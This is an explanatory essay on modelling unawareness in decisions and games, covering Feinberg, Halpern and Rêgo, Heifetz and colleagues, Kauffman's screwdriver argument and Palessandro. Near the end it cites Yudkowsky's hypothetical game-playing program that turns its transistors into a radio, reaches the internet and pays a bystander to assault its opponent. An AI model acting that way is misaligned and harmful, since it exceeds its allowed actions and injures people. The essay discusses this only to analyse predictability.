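A modeller could get the right price by giving the owner another false belief, that the buyer also gives the innovation zero probability. In *Games with Unawareness*, Feinberg (2020) shows how to do this systematically for games in which each player moves once, without seeing the others' moves. He starts with a collection of ordinary games that describe how each player sees the situation, how each thinks the others see it, and so on, and turns it into a single game of Harsanyi's kind. Each view of the situation becomes a type that is certain its view is correct. Feinberg adds back the actions missing from a view, with payoffs so bad that nobody would choose them.

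The translation preserves only some predictions. In one of Feinberg's examples, Alice has a secret move, a₃. Bob has found out about it, and he knows that Alice does not realise this. Each cell lists Alice's payoff first, then Bob's.

| | Bob plays b₁ | Bob plays b₂ | Bob plays b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays a₁ | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Alice plays a₂ | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Alice plays a₃ | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

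Alice thinks that Bob sees only the first two rows. If neither player randomises, that smaller game has two equilibria, a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁. Alice plays a₃ if she expects b₂, hoping for a payoff of 4, and a₂ if she expects b₁.

Feinberg extends Nash equilibrium by requiring that the expected behaviour be the same whenever two views of the game are the same. Bob knows how Alice sees the game, so he must correctly predict what she will do. If she expects b₂ and plays a₃, he plays b₃, and they get 0 and 1. If she expects b₁ and plays a₂, he plays b₁, and they get 2 each.

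In the translated game, Alice and the Alice that Bob has in mind are separate types, and they need not behave the same way. Bob can think she expects b₂ when she actually expects b₁. This makes two more outcomes possible, a₂ with b₃ and a₃ with b₁.

Treating an unforeseen action as a very unlikely one loses nothing if the modeller requires only that players choose sensibly given what they expect, and expect others to do the same. Feinberg proves that the two descriptions give the same results under this weaker requirement, called *rationalizability*. To recover the sharper prediction, the modeller has to work out which types see the same game, which in effect means rebuilding the game with unawareness.

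For a single agent, Schipper describes a similar shortcut. The modeller pools the states from all the spaces into one list and gives zero probability to every state outside the agent's own space. In the share sale, the pooled list has nine states, and all the owner's probability is on two of them. "There is an innovation" and "there is no innovation" can both have zero probability, because the two events no longer cover the whole list. Schipper proves that this model fits exactly the same choices as the model with several spaces.

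These zeros cannot be the owner's own beliefs, though, because he cannot assign a probability to an innovation he has never thought of. The pooled list also no longer shows which event is the negation of which, so the modeller needs the original family of spaces to distinguish an innovation the owner has ruled out from one he has never thought of.

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, challenge the 1998 result. Its proof requires the conditions on unawareness to hold in every state. But some states are in a model only to represent what the agent considers possible, and Fritz and Lederman see no reason to impose the conditions there. They construct a model with three states. In the state that the model is meant to describe, all four conditions hold and the agent is unaware of an event. In another state, the agent knows that it is unaware of this event,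 so line 3 of the proof fails.

It is strange for an agent to consider such a state possible. Fritz and Lederman reply that their opponents also use strange states, in which "p or not p" is not true.

They also find a result that is harder to avoid, because its assumptions need to hold in only one state. Suppose that an agent aware of "not p" is aware of p, and that an agent aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q. On a single list, any event E contains the same states as "E and Ω", so an agent aware of E is aware of Ω, and therefore of its negation, ∅. But ∅ contains the same states as "∅ and F" for any event F, so the agent is aware of every event.

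Fritz and Lederman respond by rejecting the assumption about "and" when awareness means paying attention to something or having the concepts to think about it. On a single list, "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" is the same event as "there is a sheep and there is no sheep", because neither is true in any state. Someone with no concept of a black hole can think about the second. This is consistent, but the model then cannot distinguish thinking about an impossible sheep from thinking about an impossible black hole.

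Even if Fritz and Lederman are right to keep a single list, their approach does not support the zero-probability proposal. When they apply their model to choices, the probability of an event that the agent isn't attending to is undefined, not zero.

### When zero is good enough

Giving an unforeseen action zero probability does no harm as long as the model predicts the right choice and nothing changes what the agent is aware of, as in the down/across game. The same is true of the as-if model of the employee and the training scheme. As the contracts show, the modeller should also check whether any option pays out differently when the missing event does *not* happen. With several players, as in the share sale, the modeller must also specify what each believes about the others' beliefs.

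The shortcut is less useful when someone can tell the agent what it has missed. Feinberg describes a baker who is due to deliver to a café on Monday. The café owner sees unexpected roadworks, which give the delivery a 50 per cent chance of failing. The baker has not thought of roadworks. Under their contract, she can deliver on Tuesday at full price if something unforeseen prevents a Monday delivery. The café owner gains 2 from a Monday delivery and loses 2 from a Tuesday one. If he says nothing, she tries to deliver on Monday, and he gets 0 on average. If he phones to tell her about the roadworks, she waits until Tuesday and he loses 2, so he does not phone.

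The café owner's decision depends on what the baker would do after his call. If the modeller has given roadworks a probability of zero, the baker learns from the call that a zero-probability event has happened, and Bayes' rule does not determine what she should believe next. The modeller then needs a separate rule for the baker's new beliefs, without which the café owner cannot decide whether to phone.

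## How can a game include a move that a player has not thought of?

If A has never thought of B's move "down", no single tree can describe the down/across game for both players. Game theorists therefore draw several trees and specify which one each player thinks is the real game.

### Several games and a map between them

Halpern and Rêgo build such a game in three steps.

1. They start with the *underlying game*, an ordinary tree containing every move that the players can really make.
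2. They draw up a set of *augmented games*. An augmented game is a tree that also records, at each point, which paths through the underlying game the player about to move has in mind. It may include extra chance moves that determine what a player is aware of. The modeller has one augmented game, and there is another for every game that some player could take to be the real one.
3. They connect the games with a map, F. For each point in each game, F specifies which game the player about to move believes it is playing, and which information set in that game it believes it has reached.

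Representing an A who has never thought of B's move "down" requires two augmented games. The modeller's game is the full tree, and A's game is the same tree without that move. F links A's opening move in the modeller's game to the start of A's game, so A makes its choice using A's game. As before, A chooses its own "down", and the choice takes effect in the modeller's game. If A went across instead, B would see the full tree, because F links B's turn in the modeller's game to that same game.

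Halpern and Rêgo put conditions on F so that the players' beliefs make sense. The game a player believes in contains exactly the paths that the player is aware of. A player who has never thought of a move can't believe that someone else is thinking of it. Players do not forget moves, and a player's view of the game changes only when the player becomes aware of more moves. The modeller can still let awareness change during play, for instance by having B notice "down" only because A has gone across. Two players may be aware of the same moves but believe in different games, because they disagree about what a third player has noticed.

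### When A doubts that B has noticed the move

In Halpern and Rêgo's main example, A and B are both aware of every move, but A thinks there is a probability p that B is unaware of "down". If B is aware of "down", B knows that A assigns this probability. The example needs three augmented games.

| Game | What it contains | Who believes in it |
|---|---|---|
| The modeller's game | The full tree | B, if it is aware of "down" |
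| A's game | A chance move that makes B unaware of "down" with probability p, followed by the full tree | A |
| The small game | The tree without B's "down" | B, if it is unaware of "down", and A as this B imagines it |

An unaware B can only go across, which gives A 0, and an aware B plays "down", which gives A 2. Going across is therefore worth p × 0 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2(1 − p) to A. Stopping is worth 1, so A goes across if p is less than ½.

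Suppose that p is 0.6. "Across" is then worth only 0.8 to A, so A stops and both players get 1. If A had gone across, A would have got 2 and B would have got 3. Both players know every available move, and A is mistaken only about what B has noticed. B would gain 2 by convincing A that B knows about "down", but B has no chance to tell A this in the game.

The calculation has the same form as the earlier one with a "blocked" B, who knew about "down" but avoided it because its payoff was terrible. The unaware B, however, assumes that A is unaware of "down" too, and so expects A to stop. If A goes across, this B sees A give up a sure 1 for what looks like a certain 0. In a standard game, B would have to treat such a move as a mistake. Rêgo and Halpern (2007) point out in their follow-up paper, *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, that B might instead realise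 that it hasn't thought of something.

Their follow-up also has an example in which a mistake about awareness does much more harm. One player has a safe move that would give both players 1, and another move, L, that she wrongly believes her opponent has never thought of. She plays L, expecting to surprise her opponent. But the opponent has foreseen it, and the players get −10 and −1. The opponent would have done better if she had revealed beforehand that she knew about L.

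Such mistakes can also help both players. In *Games with Unawareness*, two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma ten times. In each round they get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Both know the whole game, but each believes that the other has not thought of defecting but would learn of it as soon as anyone defected. Each therefore cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, expecting 9 × 2 + 3 = 21. Since both defect, they get 18 each. With common knowledge of the game, they would have defected throughout and got 0 each.

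A small change in what the players believe about each other changes the result. Suppose each player knows that the other has thought of defecting, but believes that the other doesn't realise they know. Each then expects the other to defect in round ten and so defects first, in round nine, and they get 16 each.

### One strategy for each game a player believes in

Ordinary Nash equilibrium does not suit these games, because an unaware A can't work out a best reply to a strategy that uses moves it has never thought of. Giving B a single strategy is also a problem, because B acts differently depending on whether it has noticed "down". Halpern and Rêgo therefore give each player a separate *local strategy* for every game that the player believes it is playing at some point in the model.

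Write σ(i, G) for what player i does when it believes that G is the real game, and σ* for a complete set of local strategies. Then σ* is a *generalized Nash equilibrium* if, for every such pair (i, G) and every alternative local strategy τ,

EU(i, G, σ*) ≥ EU(i, G, σ* with τ in place of σ*(i, G)),

where EU is player i's expected payoff, calculated inside G. In other words, each version of a player does as well as it can in the game it believes in, given what the others do there.

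The definition treats A as a different agent for each game that A might believe is being played. Halpern and Rêgo defend this by arguing that when A discovers a move, it can no longer change what it did earlier, and that before the discovery it had no idea it would ever see the game differently.

The example with the doubtful A has four local strategies and, when p is not exactly ½, these equilibria:

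| | If p < ½ | If p > ½ | For any p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, believing in A's game | across | down | down |
| B, aware of "down" | down | down | across |
| A, as the unaware B imagines it | down | down | down |
| B, unaware of "down" | across | across | across |
| Payoffs of A and B in the modeller's game | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the equilibrium that holds for any p, A stops because the aware B plans to play "across". This is the same empty threat as in the second equilibrium of the original down/across game.

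One defence of such threats is to imagine that each player writes a computer program to play the game, starts it and leaves. B's threat is then believable because B can't withdraw it. Rêgo and Halpern reply that in games with unawareness, a player cannot write a program for the whole game at the start. A player who discovers new moves has to write a new program, and can drop earlier threats when doing so. This reply is less convincing for the down/across game, where B discovers nothing, but it is still a good reason not to rely on the defence in general.

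Rêgo and Halpern therefore extend *sequential equilibrium*, which requires a best reply at every information set, including those that play never reaches. B must then plan to play "down", which rules out the equilibrium with the empty threat.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

Halpern and Rêgo combine all the augmented games into one standard game to prove that every game of this kind has a generalized Nash equilibrium. In the standard game, chance moves first and picks one of the augmented games, each with positive probability. Each original player is replaced by a separate player for each game they might believe they are playing, so the example with the doubtful A becomes a four-player game.

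Two further rules make the joined game work:

- It leaves out every path on which a player makes a move that it is unaware of. A's game, for example, contains B's "down" even where B is unaware of it, because A knows about the move. The joined game drops that branch.
- A player gets its usual payoff if chance has picked the game it believes in, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose chance picks each of the three games with probability ⅓. The A who believes in A's game also makes A's move in the modeller's game, but gets a payoff of 0 there whatever happens. "Across" therefore gives this player an expected payoff of ⅓ × 2(1 − p), and "down" gives ⅓ × 1. The factor of ⅓ cancels, so the threshold is the same as before.

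This cancelling works for every player and for any positive probabilities, so the Nash equilibria of the joined game match the generalized Nash equilibria of the original one. It remains to show that the joined game has a Nash equilibrium. Beliefs about other people's awareness can go on without end and produce infinitely many players, and games with infinitely many players sometimes have no equilibrium. The joined game does have one, because each player has only finitely many strategies and a payoff that depends on only finitely many other players.

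Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2012) warn in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* that adding an opening chance move is not enough to turn a collection of believed games into a standard game. In a standard game, a player considers every point in its information set possible and has the same moves at each. An unaware player considers only points in the game it believes it is playing possible, but it behaves the same way at the matching points of richer games, where it may actually have more moves. Halpern and Rêgo's construction avoids this problem for Nash equilibrium by removing the extra moves and making the other games irrelevant to the player's payoff.

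Sequential equilibrium must be modified further, which Rêgo and Halpern explain with a prisoner's dilemma in which A can escape before B moves. Escaping gives A 5, so A escapes and B never moves. B must still have a belief about how its turn could have come. In the joined game, B may be certain that chance picked a game other than the one B believes in. B's payoffs in that other game are all 0, so B might as well cooperate, even though defecting is always better in the game B believes in. Rêgo and Halpern rule this out by requiring each player to assign probability only to the points it considers possible, and they prove that an equilibrium meeting this requirement always exists.

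### A forest of trees

Heifetz and colleagues offer a simpler design than Halpern and Rêgo's. Halpern and Rêgo keep the information sets separate from the record of what each player has in mind, and several of their conditions serve only to keep the two consistent. Heifetz and colleagues start with one tree of physical moves and add smaller trees made by cutting branches off it. A player's information set at a point in one tree may lie in a smaller tree. For example, if A has never thought of B's "down", A's information set at the start of the full tree contains only the starting point of the tree without "down".

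The location of an information set shows what the player is aware of, and its contents show what the player considers possible. Foo and Schipper (2026) prefer this design in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* because an information set then describes a player's whole state of mind. They add that the competing frameworks all represent the same kind of unawareness, so choosing between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

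Heifetz and colleagues illustrate their design with a choice of concerts. Two friends, here called Clara and Dan, each choose a concert without knowing the other's choice. Clara's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Dan: Bach | Dan: Stravinsky | Dan: Mozart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara: Bach | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Clara: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Clara: Mozart | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

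Dan has never heard of the Mozart concert, and Clara decides whether to tell him. If she tells him, he goes to it whatever he expects her to do, so she goes too and gets a payoff of 2. If she doesn't, his information set lies in a smaller tree with only two concerts, where Clara never had anything to tell him. He might reasonably go to either. Meeting him at the Bach concert would give Clara 3, so she does best to keep quiet and go there if she thinks the chance of meeting him is more than ⅔. They may end up together at Mozart, together at Bach, or apart, with Clara at Bach and Dan at Stravinsky.

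Now suppose that Dan knows about the Mozart concert, but it is in a distant town and he can get there only if Clara lends him her car. If she refuses, he can infer that she is hoping for 3 from the Bach concert, because she has given up a payoff of 2. He therefore goes to the Bach concert, and because Clara can foresee this, she keeps the car. Meeting at the Bach concert is now the only possible outcome. Game theorists call this reasoning from past moves *forward induction*. A Dan who has never heard of the Mozart concert can't reason this way, because he doesn't know that Clara had anything to decide. Deleting the Mozart concert from his options would treat him like the Dan who was refused the car, and so give the wrong prediction.

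Unawareness makes behaviour harder to predict in this example, but it can also make it easier. *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2023) changes the payoffs in a similar game between Rowena and Colin, who have options B, S and M. Colin now has a reason to choose S only if he thinks Rowena may choose M. If he knows about M but cannot choose it himself, he may well think she may choose it. If he has never thought of M, he is sure to choose B. Rowena can foresee this, so she doesn't tell him about M and chooses M herself.

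### Why a player cannot plan a full strategy

In a standard game, a strategy is a complete plan that a player could write down before play begins. Dan's strategy has one part for the case where Clara tells him about the Mozart concert and another for the case where she doesn't. He can't plan for being told, because he doesn't know there is anything to tell, and we couldn't ask him for a plan without telling him about the concert. The model still has to include his reaction to being told, because Clara has to predict it when she decides whether to speak. Schipper says that the modeller specifies this reaction as part of describing the situation.

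Heifetz and colleagues also assume that players expect to keep their present view of the game, even if a discovery is about to overturn it. (This does not suit a player who suspects that it is missing something, for whom modellers can add placeholder moves.)

Unawareness also limits how a player can act at random. A fully aware player can draw a complete plan by lot before the game or randomise at each turn. In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that if a player forgets nothing, any lottery over complete plans has the same effect as some way of randomising turn by turn. An unaware player can draw lots only among the partial plans she can think of. Foo and Schipper prove that Kuhn's result still holds with unawareness, provided that players do not invent false memories to explain how they reached their present position. A modeller can therefore describe random behaviour one turn at a time, without assuming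 that anyone has a complete plan.

### Sensible play without equilibrium

Heifetz and colleagues doubt that equilibrium suits these games at all. People might reach an equilibrium by learning, or they might share a convention about how to play. But every discovery is a surprise, and once a player's view of the game has changed, it is hard to see where a convention for the rest of the game would come from. (Whether an equilibrium would survive repeated play is a separate question.)

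They use *extensive-form rationalizability* instead, which works by elimination:

1. Keep a strategy only if there are beliefs about the other players that make it a best reply wherever the player may have to move.
2. Require players to believe that the others are using strategies that have survived so far, unless none of those could have led to the current point. Remove any strategy that is no longer a best reply.
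3. Repeat the second step until it removes nothing more.

In the concert game, the first step removes Clara's strategy of keeping quiet and going to the Mozart concert alone, because it gives her 0. It also removes every strategy in which Dan hears about the Mozart concert and doesn't go. Clara can then count on 2 if she tells him about the concert. The second step therefore removes keeping quiet and going to the Stravinsky concert, because that gives her at most 1. Heifetz and colleagues prove that in a finite game, some strategies always remain.

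When A doubts that B has noticed "down", the procedure gives the same threshold as the calculation above. An aware B must play "down" if its turn comes, so A goes across if p is less than ½ and stops if p is greater. This prediction assumes only that A expects B to be sensible, which is weaker than assuming that A and B have somehow arrived at matching strategies.

Rêgo and Halpern relate rationalizability to equilibrium in games where everyone moves once, without seeing the others' moves, and knows all the available moves, though this need not be common knowledge. They prove that, roughly, a strategy is rationalizable if and only if it belongs to a generalized Nash equilibrium for some choice of the games that the players believe in. So if the modeller may choose those games freely, assuming equilibrium rules out no rationalizable strategies.

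### The modeller still knows every move

Even in these models, the modeller has to put B's "down" into the underlying game. Halpern and Rêgo assume that the modeller knows every player and every move, and Foo and Schipper note that their forest of trees implies an objective set of rules. The unforeseen move is new to A but not to the modeller, so these models do not provide a theory of surprises that nobody foresaw.

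The objection is correct, but it matters less when the modeller knows more than the people in the model. Someone studying a company that relies on its customers' ignorance can list the complaints procedure that the customers have overlooked. Heifetz and colleagues mention work by Filiz-Ozbay on an insurer who knows about risks that a customer has not considered and, in equilibrium, does not always reveal them. The insurer's choice of whether to reveal those risks cannot be represented in a model that gives both sides the same list.

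*Games with Unawareness* shows that each player's view of the situation, including its view of what the others are unaware of, is itself a game with unawareness that meets the same conditions as the modeller's game. If B knows that A has never thought of "down", B can analyse A exactly as the modeller does. The modeller therefore has no special position in the theory. The modeller's game could itself be one person's view within a richer game, so the analysis makes sense even if the modeller has missed something.

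A player's model may still be wrong. In a longer version of the story, the café owner decides not to tell the baker about the roadworks, but one of her employees lives nearby and texts her about them. The baker waits until Tuesday, and the café owner loses 2. He had allowed for the baker's ignorance and reasoned correctly from there, but he had never thought of the employee, so he could not have predicted this loss using his model.

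The modeller also has to decide how players interpret a surprise. In another example from Heifetz and colleagues, an official chooses between policies 0 and 1 on the advice of an expert. The expert knows which of two states the world is in and wants the official to choose the matching policy. Choosing the wrong policy lowers each player's payoff by 1, and lying lowers the expert's payoff by a further 10. The official has never thought of the state in which policy 1 is better. When the expert recommends policy 1, she can only conclude that he has told an irrational lie that lowers his own payoff, so she chooses policy 0.

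If she had considered the second state and given it zero probability, rationalizability would imply that she follows the advice, because only that state makes the expert's behaviour rational. Or the surprise might lead her to imagine a different state, in which the expert is honest but his interests conflict with hers. She would then again choose policy 0. Rêgo and Halpern likewise treat changes in awareness as part of the description of the game, not as something the equilibrium determines. To predict the official's choice, the modeller therefore needs evidence about how people in her position interpret advice that makes no sense to them.

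## Could every possible action be listed in advance?

Modellers, like players, can overlook possible actions. They might try to avoid this by describing actions in such fine detail that none is left out. For instance, the email that would have enrolled the employee in the training scheme is on a finite list of strings, and whatever Schwarz's robot does is a sequence of commands from its built-in list. On this view, any action that seems new was already on the list, but nobody had picked it out.

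Standard theories of learning agents start from a list of all possible actions. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023), a very general account of agents that learn from rewards, begins with a set of actions and a set of observations. It defines an agent as any rule that takes in the history so far and returns a probability for each action. The set of actions must be *countable*, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end. Even an agent that never stops learning keeps the same set of actions. AIXI, the ideal learner that considers every computable environment, also has a fixed set of actions, so it knows which actions it has even though it is unsure what they will do.

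The definition still allows a wide range of behaviour. An agent that can output only 0 or 1 can write any text, given enough steps, because computers store text as strings of 0s and 1s. If someone in the personnel office reads its output, the agent can enrol in a course without having a separate action for enrolling. The definition excludes a joint that can take any angle in a continuous range, because those angles are uncountable. But real motors have limited precision, so a modeller loses little by rounding the angles.

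### Potential actions and useful actions

The main difficulty is the length of the list. Suppose a robot has 20 joints and each joint has 10 settings. At each step, it can choose among 10²⁰ combinations. Trying them all at a rate of a million per second would take about three million years. A movement that lasts ten steps has 10²⁰⁰ possible versions.

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, therefore distinguish *potential* actions from *useful* ones. In a video game, the potential actions might be all combinations of mouse movements, key presses and eye movements in front of a webcam. The useful actions are the few combinations that noticeably affect the game. For a mathematician looking for a proof, the potential actions could be all English texts, since one can in principle describe any proof technique in English. Hardly any of those texts describe a technique that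 works. (Halpern and colleagues go on to prove when an agent that starts with only some of the useful actions can learn to act well.)

Someone can have a complete list of potential actions and still be unaware of nearly all the useful ones. Humanoid robots such as Honda's Asimo have more than 20 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. Engineers can program such a robot by hand to walk on a level floor, but Halpern and colleagues consider this practically impossible for walking on uneven rocks. They suggest treating the designers as unaware of the actions the robot can perform, even though the designers know what every joint can do.

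The agent may also divide its options more coarsely, like the diner who chooses between pizza and pasta. A first-time player may consider only the arrow keys and never suspect that moving her eyes does anything. A mathematician thinks about proof techniques rather than strings of letters.

An action can therefore be on the modeller's list and still be new to the agent. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) defines novelty relative to the agent. Let P(i, t) be the set of possibilities for person i at time t. The person's situation is *open-ended* if P(i, t + 1) contains something that is not in P(i, t). The player's set grows when she discovers that the game responds to her eyes, even if the programmer wrote that feature years ago.

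### Three kinds of new action

Whether a fine-grained list contains a new action depends on what is new about it.

| What is new | Example | Is it on a list of basic moves? |
|---|---|---|
| A basic move | Engineers fit the robot with a suction cup | No, the modeller has to extend the list |
| A combination of old moves | The robot crosses uneven rocks, using the joints it always had | Yes |
| The effect of an old move | The robot lowers its arm onto a coconut while holding an engine block, and the coconut cracks | The movement is, but the effect is not |

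The argument for a complete list is strongest when an unforeseen action is a new combination of known elements. The robot may cross the rocks in a clever way, but its movements still consist of joint settings that the modeller could have listed in advance.

New basic moves are a limited problem if the modeller hears about them. Adding a suction cup that is either on or off only doubles the number of combinations at each step, to 2 × 10²⁰. If the robot builds the cup itself, the list already contains the movements it uses to do so. The list doesn't include the fact that those movements produce something that can lift a pane of glass, so this is a case of an unexpected effect rather than a missing action.

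Unexpected effects cause the most trouble, because agents choose actions for their effects. When the conservationist realises that the moth might eat native plants, the physical act of opening the box stays the same. But Savage defines an action by its possible outcomes, so in his sense she is now considering a different action. A complete list of her bodily movements would have included opening the box, but it would not have given her any reason to keep it shut.

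### The uses of a screwdriver

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and several co-authors argue that nobody can list such effects in advance. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) puts the argument in terms of the uses of a screwdriver:

1. The number of uses of a screwdriver, alone or with other objects, is indefinite.
2. The uses have no natural order, unlike the whole numbers.
3. Therefore no algorithm can list all the uses, and in general no algorithm can search for a new one.

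Kauffman (2014), in *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution*, says that a screwdriver has infinitely many uses, including turning a screw, opening a can of paint and stabbing an attacker. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, say more cautiously that the uses may or may not be infinite, but that nobody can know them all beforehand, because they depend on the user's changing goals, abilities and surroundings. People also can't deduce one use from another. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, a tractor chassis or a wine rack, with bottles in the cylinders. Someone who knows only that it makes a good paperweight can infer that it is heavy, but not that it has a sharp corner for cracking coconuts.

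The argument comes from biology. A physicist normally fixes the relevant variables, such as the positions and speeds of the planets, and then calculates how their values will change. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, claim that this can't work for evolution, because evolution keeps producing new variables. Their main example is the swim bladder, an organ that lets a fish float without rising or sinking. It evolved from the lungs of lungfish after water got into some of them, leaving a sac of air and water that could take on a new function. The swim bladder then gave worms and bacteria a new place to live. Longo and colleagues argue that we could not name every new function of this kind that might evolve in humans over the next three million years, because we can't name all the environments that humans might live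 in and would never know that our list was complete.

As an argument about lists, this fails at step 3. The things in a kitchen drawer have no natural order, but anyone can list them. Even an infinite collection can be listed if each item has a finite description, by ordering the descriptions by length and then alphabetically within each length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³¹ texts of 1,000 characters, and they include a description of every use of a screwdriver that a person could explain at that length.

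Most of these texts are gibberish, though, and many others describe things that a screwdriver can't do. Kauffman's argument is much stronger if we take it to be about telling the real uses from the rest. We have no general method for picking out the texts that describe something a screwdriver could do for somebody, in circumstances that may not have arisen yet. For many purposes a partial list is enough. The instructions for *CreativityBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find new uses for tools, require exactly six uses for each part of an object, one normal and five for emergencies of increasing severity. They also exclude uses that are too rare.

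### Can an algorithm find a new use?

The second half of step 3 is the claim that no algorithm can search for a new use. Roli and colleagues defend it by comparing a computer program to a set of Lego bricks. The bricks fit together in a vast number of ways, but the maker has fixed how any two can connect. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can join and cut them in ways the maker never specified. They argue that to work out that an engine block will crack a coconut, a planning program must already have three pieces of information: the block has hard, sharp corners; hitting a breakable thing against such a corner breaks it; and coconuts are breakable.

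A robot might instead try things at random and happen to hit the coconut against the block. Roli and colleagues reply that it would not know in advance to look for something hard and sharp. If the task takes several steps, and no single step looks like progress, the robot would succeed only by chance. They conclude that no algorithm can achieve general intelligence, and that living things do something that no algorithm can.

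The coconut example shows that blind search can be hopelessly slow, but not that it is impossible. A robot that remembers which movements cracked a coconut has found a new use for the engine block, whether or not it was looking for one. People can't list every use of a screwdriver either, but they still find new ones, so finding new uses doesn't require a complete list. Roli and colleagues would answer that people are not algorithms, but that assumes the conclusion their argument was supposed to prove.

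They also seem to apply different standards to people and programs. They say that a chess program's surprising move followed from the rules and the program all along, so it was unpredictable but not really new. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, say the same of current AI systems, describing them as to some extent "unpredictable but not unprestatable" ("prestate" means state in advance). But a list of possible arm movements would also have included those of the first person to open a can of paint with a screwdriver. If that person's discovery counts as new because nobody had thought of the movement *as a way to open paint*, a program's discovery can count as new for the same reason.

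### Making the list and knowing what will matter

In *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, Palessandro (2026) separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether we can list everything that might matter, and whether we can tell which of those things will ever matter. His paper is about the variables scientists need to describe a system, but both questions also apply to actions.

For a finite system that follows fixed, known rules, he shows that the answer to both questions is yes. Choosing a variable amounts to sorting the system's states into groups, such as "hot" and "cold". A finite system has a finite number of such groupings (115,975 for ten states), so a complete list exists. The system must also eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on, so anyone who follows it up to that point has seen every variable that will ever matter.

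If the system has infinitely many states, there are uncountably many ways to group them, so no list can contain them all. Palessandro points out that this proves little by itself, because most of these groupings have no physical meaning. He therefore gives an example in which a complete list of the relevant variables exists, but nobody can work out which of them will matter.

A hypothetical machine has a display that shows 0 or 1 and an endless row of hidden digits that never change. It runs every possible computer program, switching between them after each step and returning to each one again and again. The nth program gets the number n as its input, and if it ever finishes, the machine copies the nth hidden digit to the display. Someone who wants to predict the display needs to know the nth digit at some point if and only if the nth program finishes. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that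 no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. So although the variables are easy to list (digit 1, digit 2, digit 3 and so on), no algorithm can determine for each digit whether it will ever matter. Anyone who watches the machine for long enough will see each digit that matters get copied, but waiting cannot show in general that a digit will never matter.

A robot with 10²⁰ settings and a limited number of steps is finite. If its surroundings are finite too, Palessandro's result gives no reason to think that its useful actions are unknowable in principle. He accepts that surveying a finite system may still take more time, memory or energy than anyone has. For real agents, a complete list of actions therefore probably exists, as its defenders claim, but Kauffman is right that having it would not tell us what we want to know.

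### When the agent knows more than the modeller

In most of the examples so far, the modeller knows at least as much as the agents in the model, but sometimes an agent knows more. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. He gives the example of a strong chess program playing a novice, who can't imagine everything the program might do on the board.

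When we can't foresee an agent's actions, the usual reason is that the agent is more capable than we are. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, you could play at least as well by making those moves. But an agent less capable than a person can still surprise us by searching among options that people find hard to think about.

A chess novice knows the rules, so only the way the program combines its moves is new to him. Yudkowsky uses the term *strong* uncontainability for agents that rely on facts we don't know. Suppose people in the 11th century want to cool a house. They could understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river. If someone showed them a drawing of an air conditioner, they wouldn't recognise it as a solution, because they don't know how pressure affects temperature or what electricity can do. A modeller from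 that time could list every drawing that fits on a sheet of parchment. The list would include the air conditioner, but the modeller would have no reason to pick it out.

### What can still be predicted

The novice can predict that he will lose to the chess program without being able to predict its moves, as long as he knows the program's goal and that it is good at achieving it. If he knows only that its moves will be strange, he can't predict the result.

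Yudkowsky notes that the novice can also rule some things out, such as the program reaching out and upsetting the board. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. These predictions depend on knowing both the agent's moves and their effects. Yudkowsky imagines a program that plays noughts and crosses, but also switches its transistors so that they act as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Switching transistors was always among its basic moves, but the modeller had assumed that the only effect was to put a mark on the grid.

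How far we can trust such limits depends on how well we understand the subject. An entry on *strong uncontainability* argues that we know the rules of chemistry well enough to say that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. We understand human psychology much less well, and new ways of influencing people have often surprised us, so a modeller should be more cautious about saying what a clever agent could not persuade someone to do. The entry also argues for caution in general, because people in the 10th century could not have foreseen how equally human people in the 20th would solve their problems, and we may still have some laws of nature wrong.

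A modeller who knows a capable agent's payoffs can also predict that the agent won't knowingly choose something worse than an option the modeller can already see. Suppose that B, in the down/across game, may have other moves that the modeller has never thought of. "Down" gives B 3, so if B does something else, B must expect to get at least 3 from it, whatever the move is. But this doesn't limit what A will get, since an unknown move that gives B 4 might give A 5 or −50. A can no longer count on getting 2 by going across, and has to decide whether to take the sure 1 instead.

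## How can an agent plan for actions it cannot describe?

If A suspects that B has a move that A has never thought of, A still has to choose between "down" and "across". A can't list the missing move, but it can include a placeholder for it, as a household budget includes a line for unexpected costs.

### A placeholder for an unknown move

Halpern and Rêgo use a *virtual move* to represent an action that an agent cannot describe. In the game that A believes it is playing, B has an extra move that stands for something A has not thought of. If A has no idea what would follow that move, the game tree can end there, with A's estimates of the payoffs. Halpern and Rêgo compare these estimates to the scores that a chess program gives to positions at the edge of its search instead of examining further moves.

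A may be wrong to believe that B has another move. If B does have one, what follows may be nothing like what A's tree shows. A can also include virtual moves for itself if it expects to discover new options, and it then has a reason to delay a decision or search for them. The modeller knows every move, so it needs no virtual moves. Every game of this kind has a generalized Nash equilibrium, by the same proof as before.

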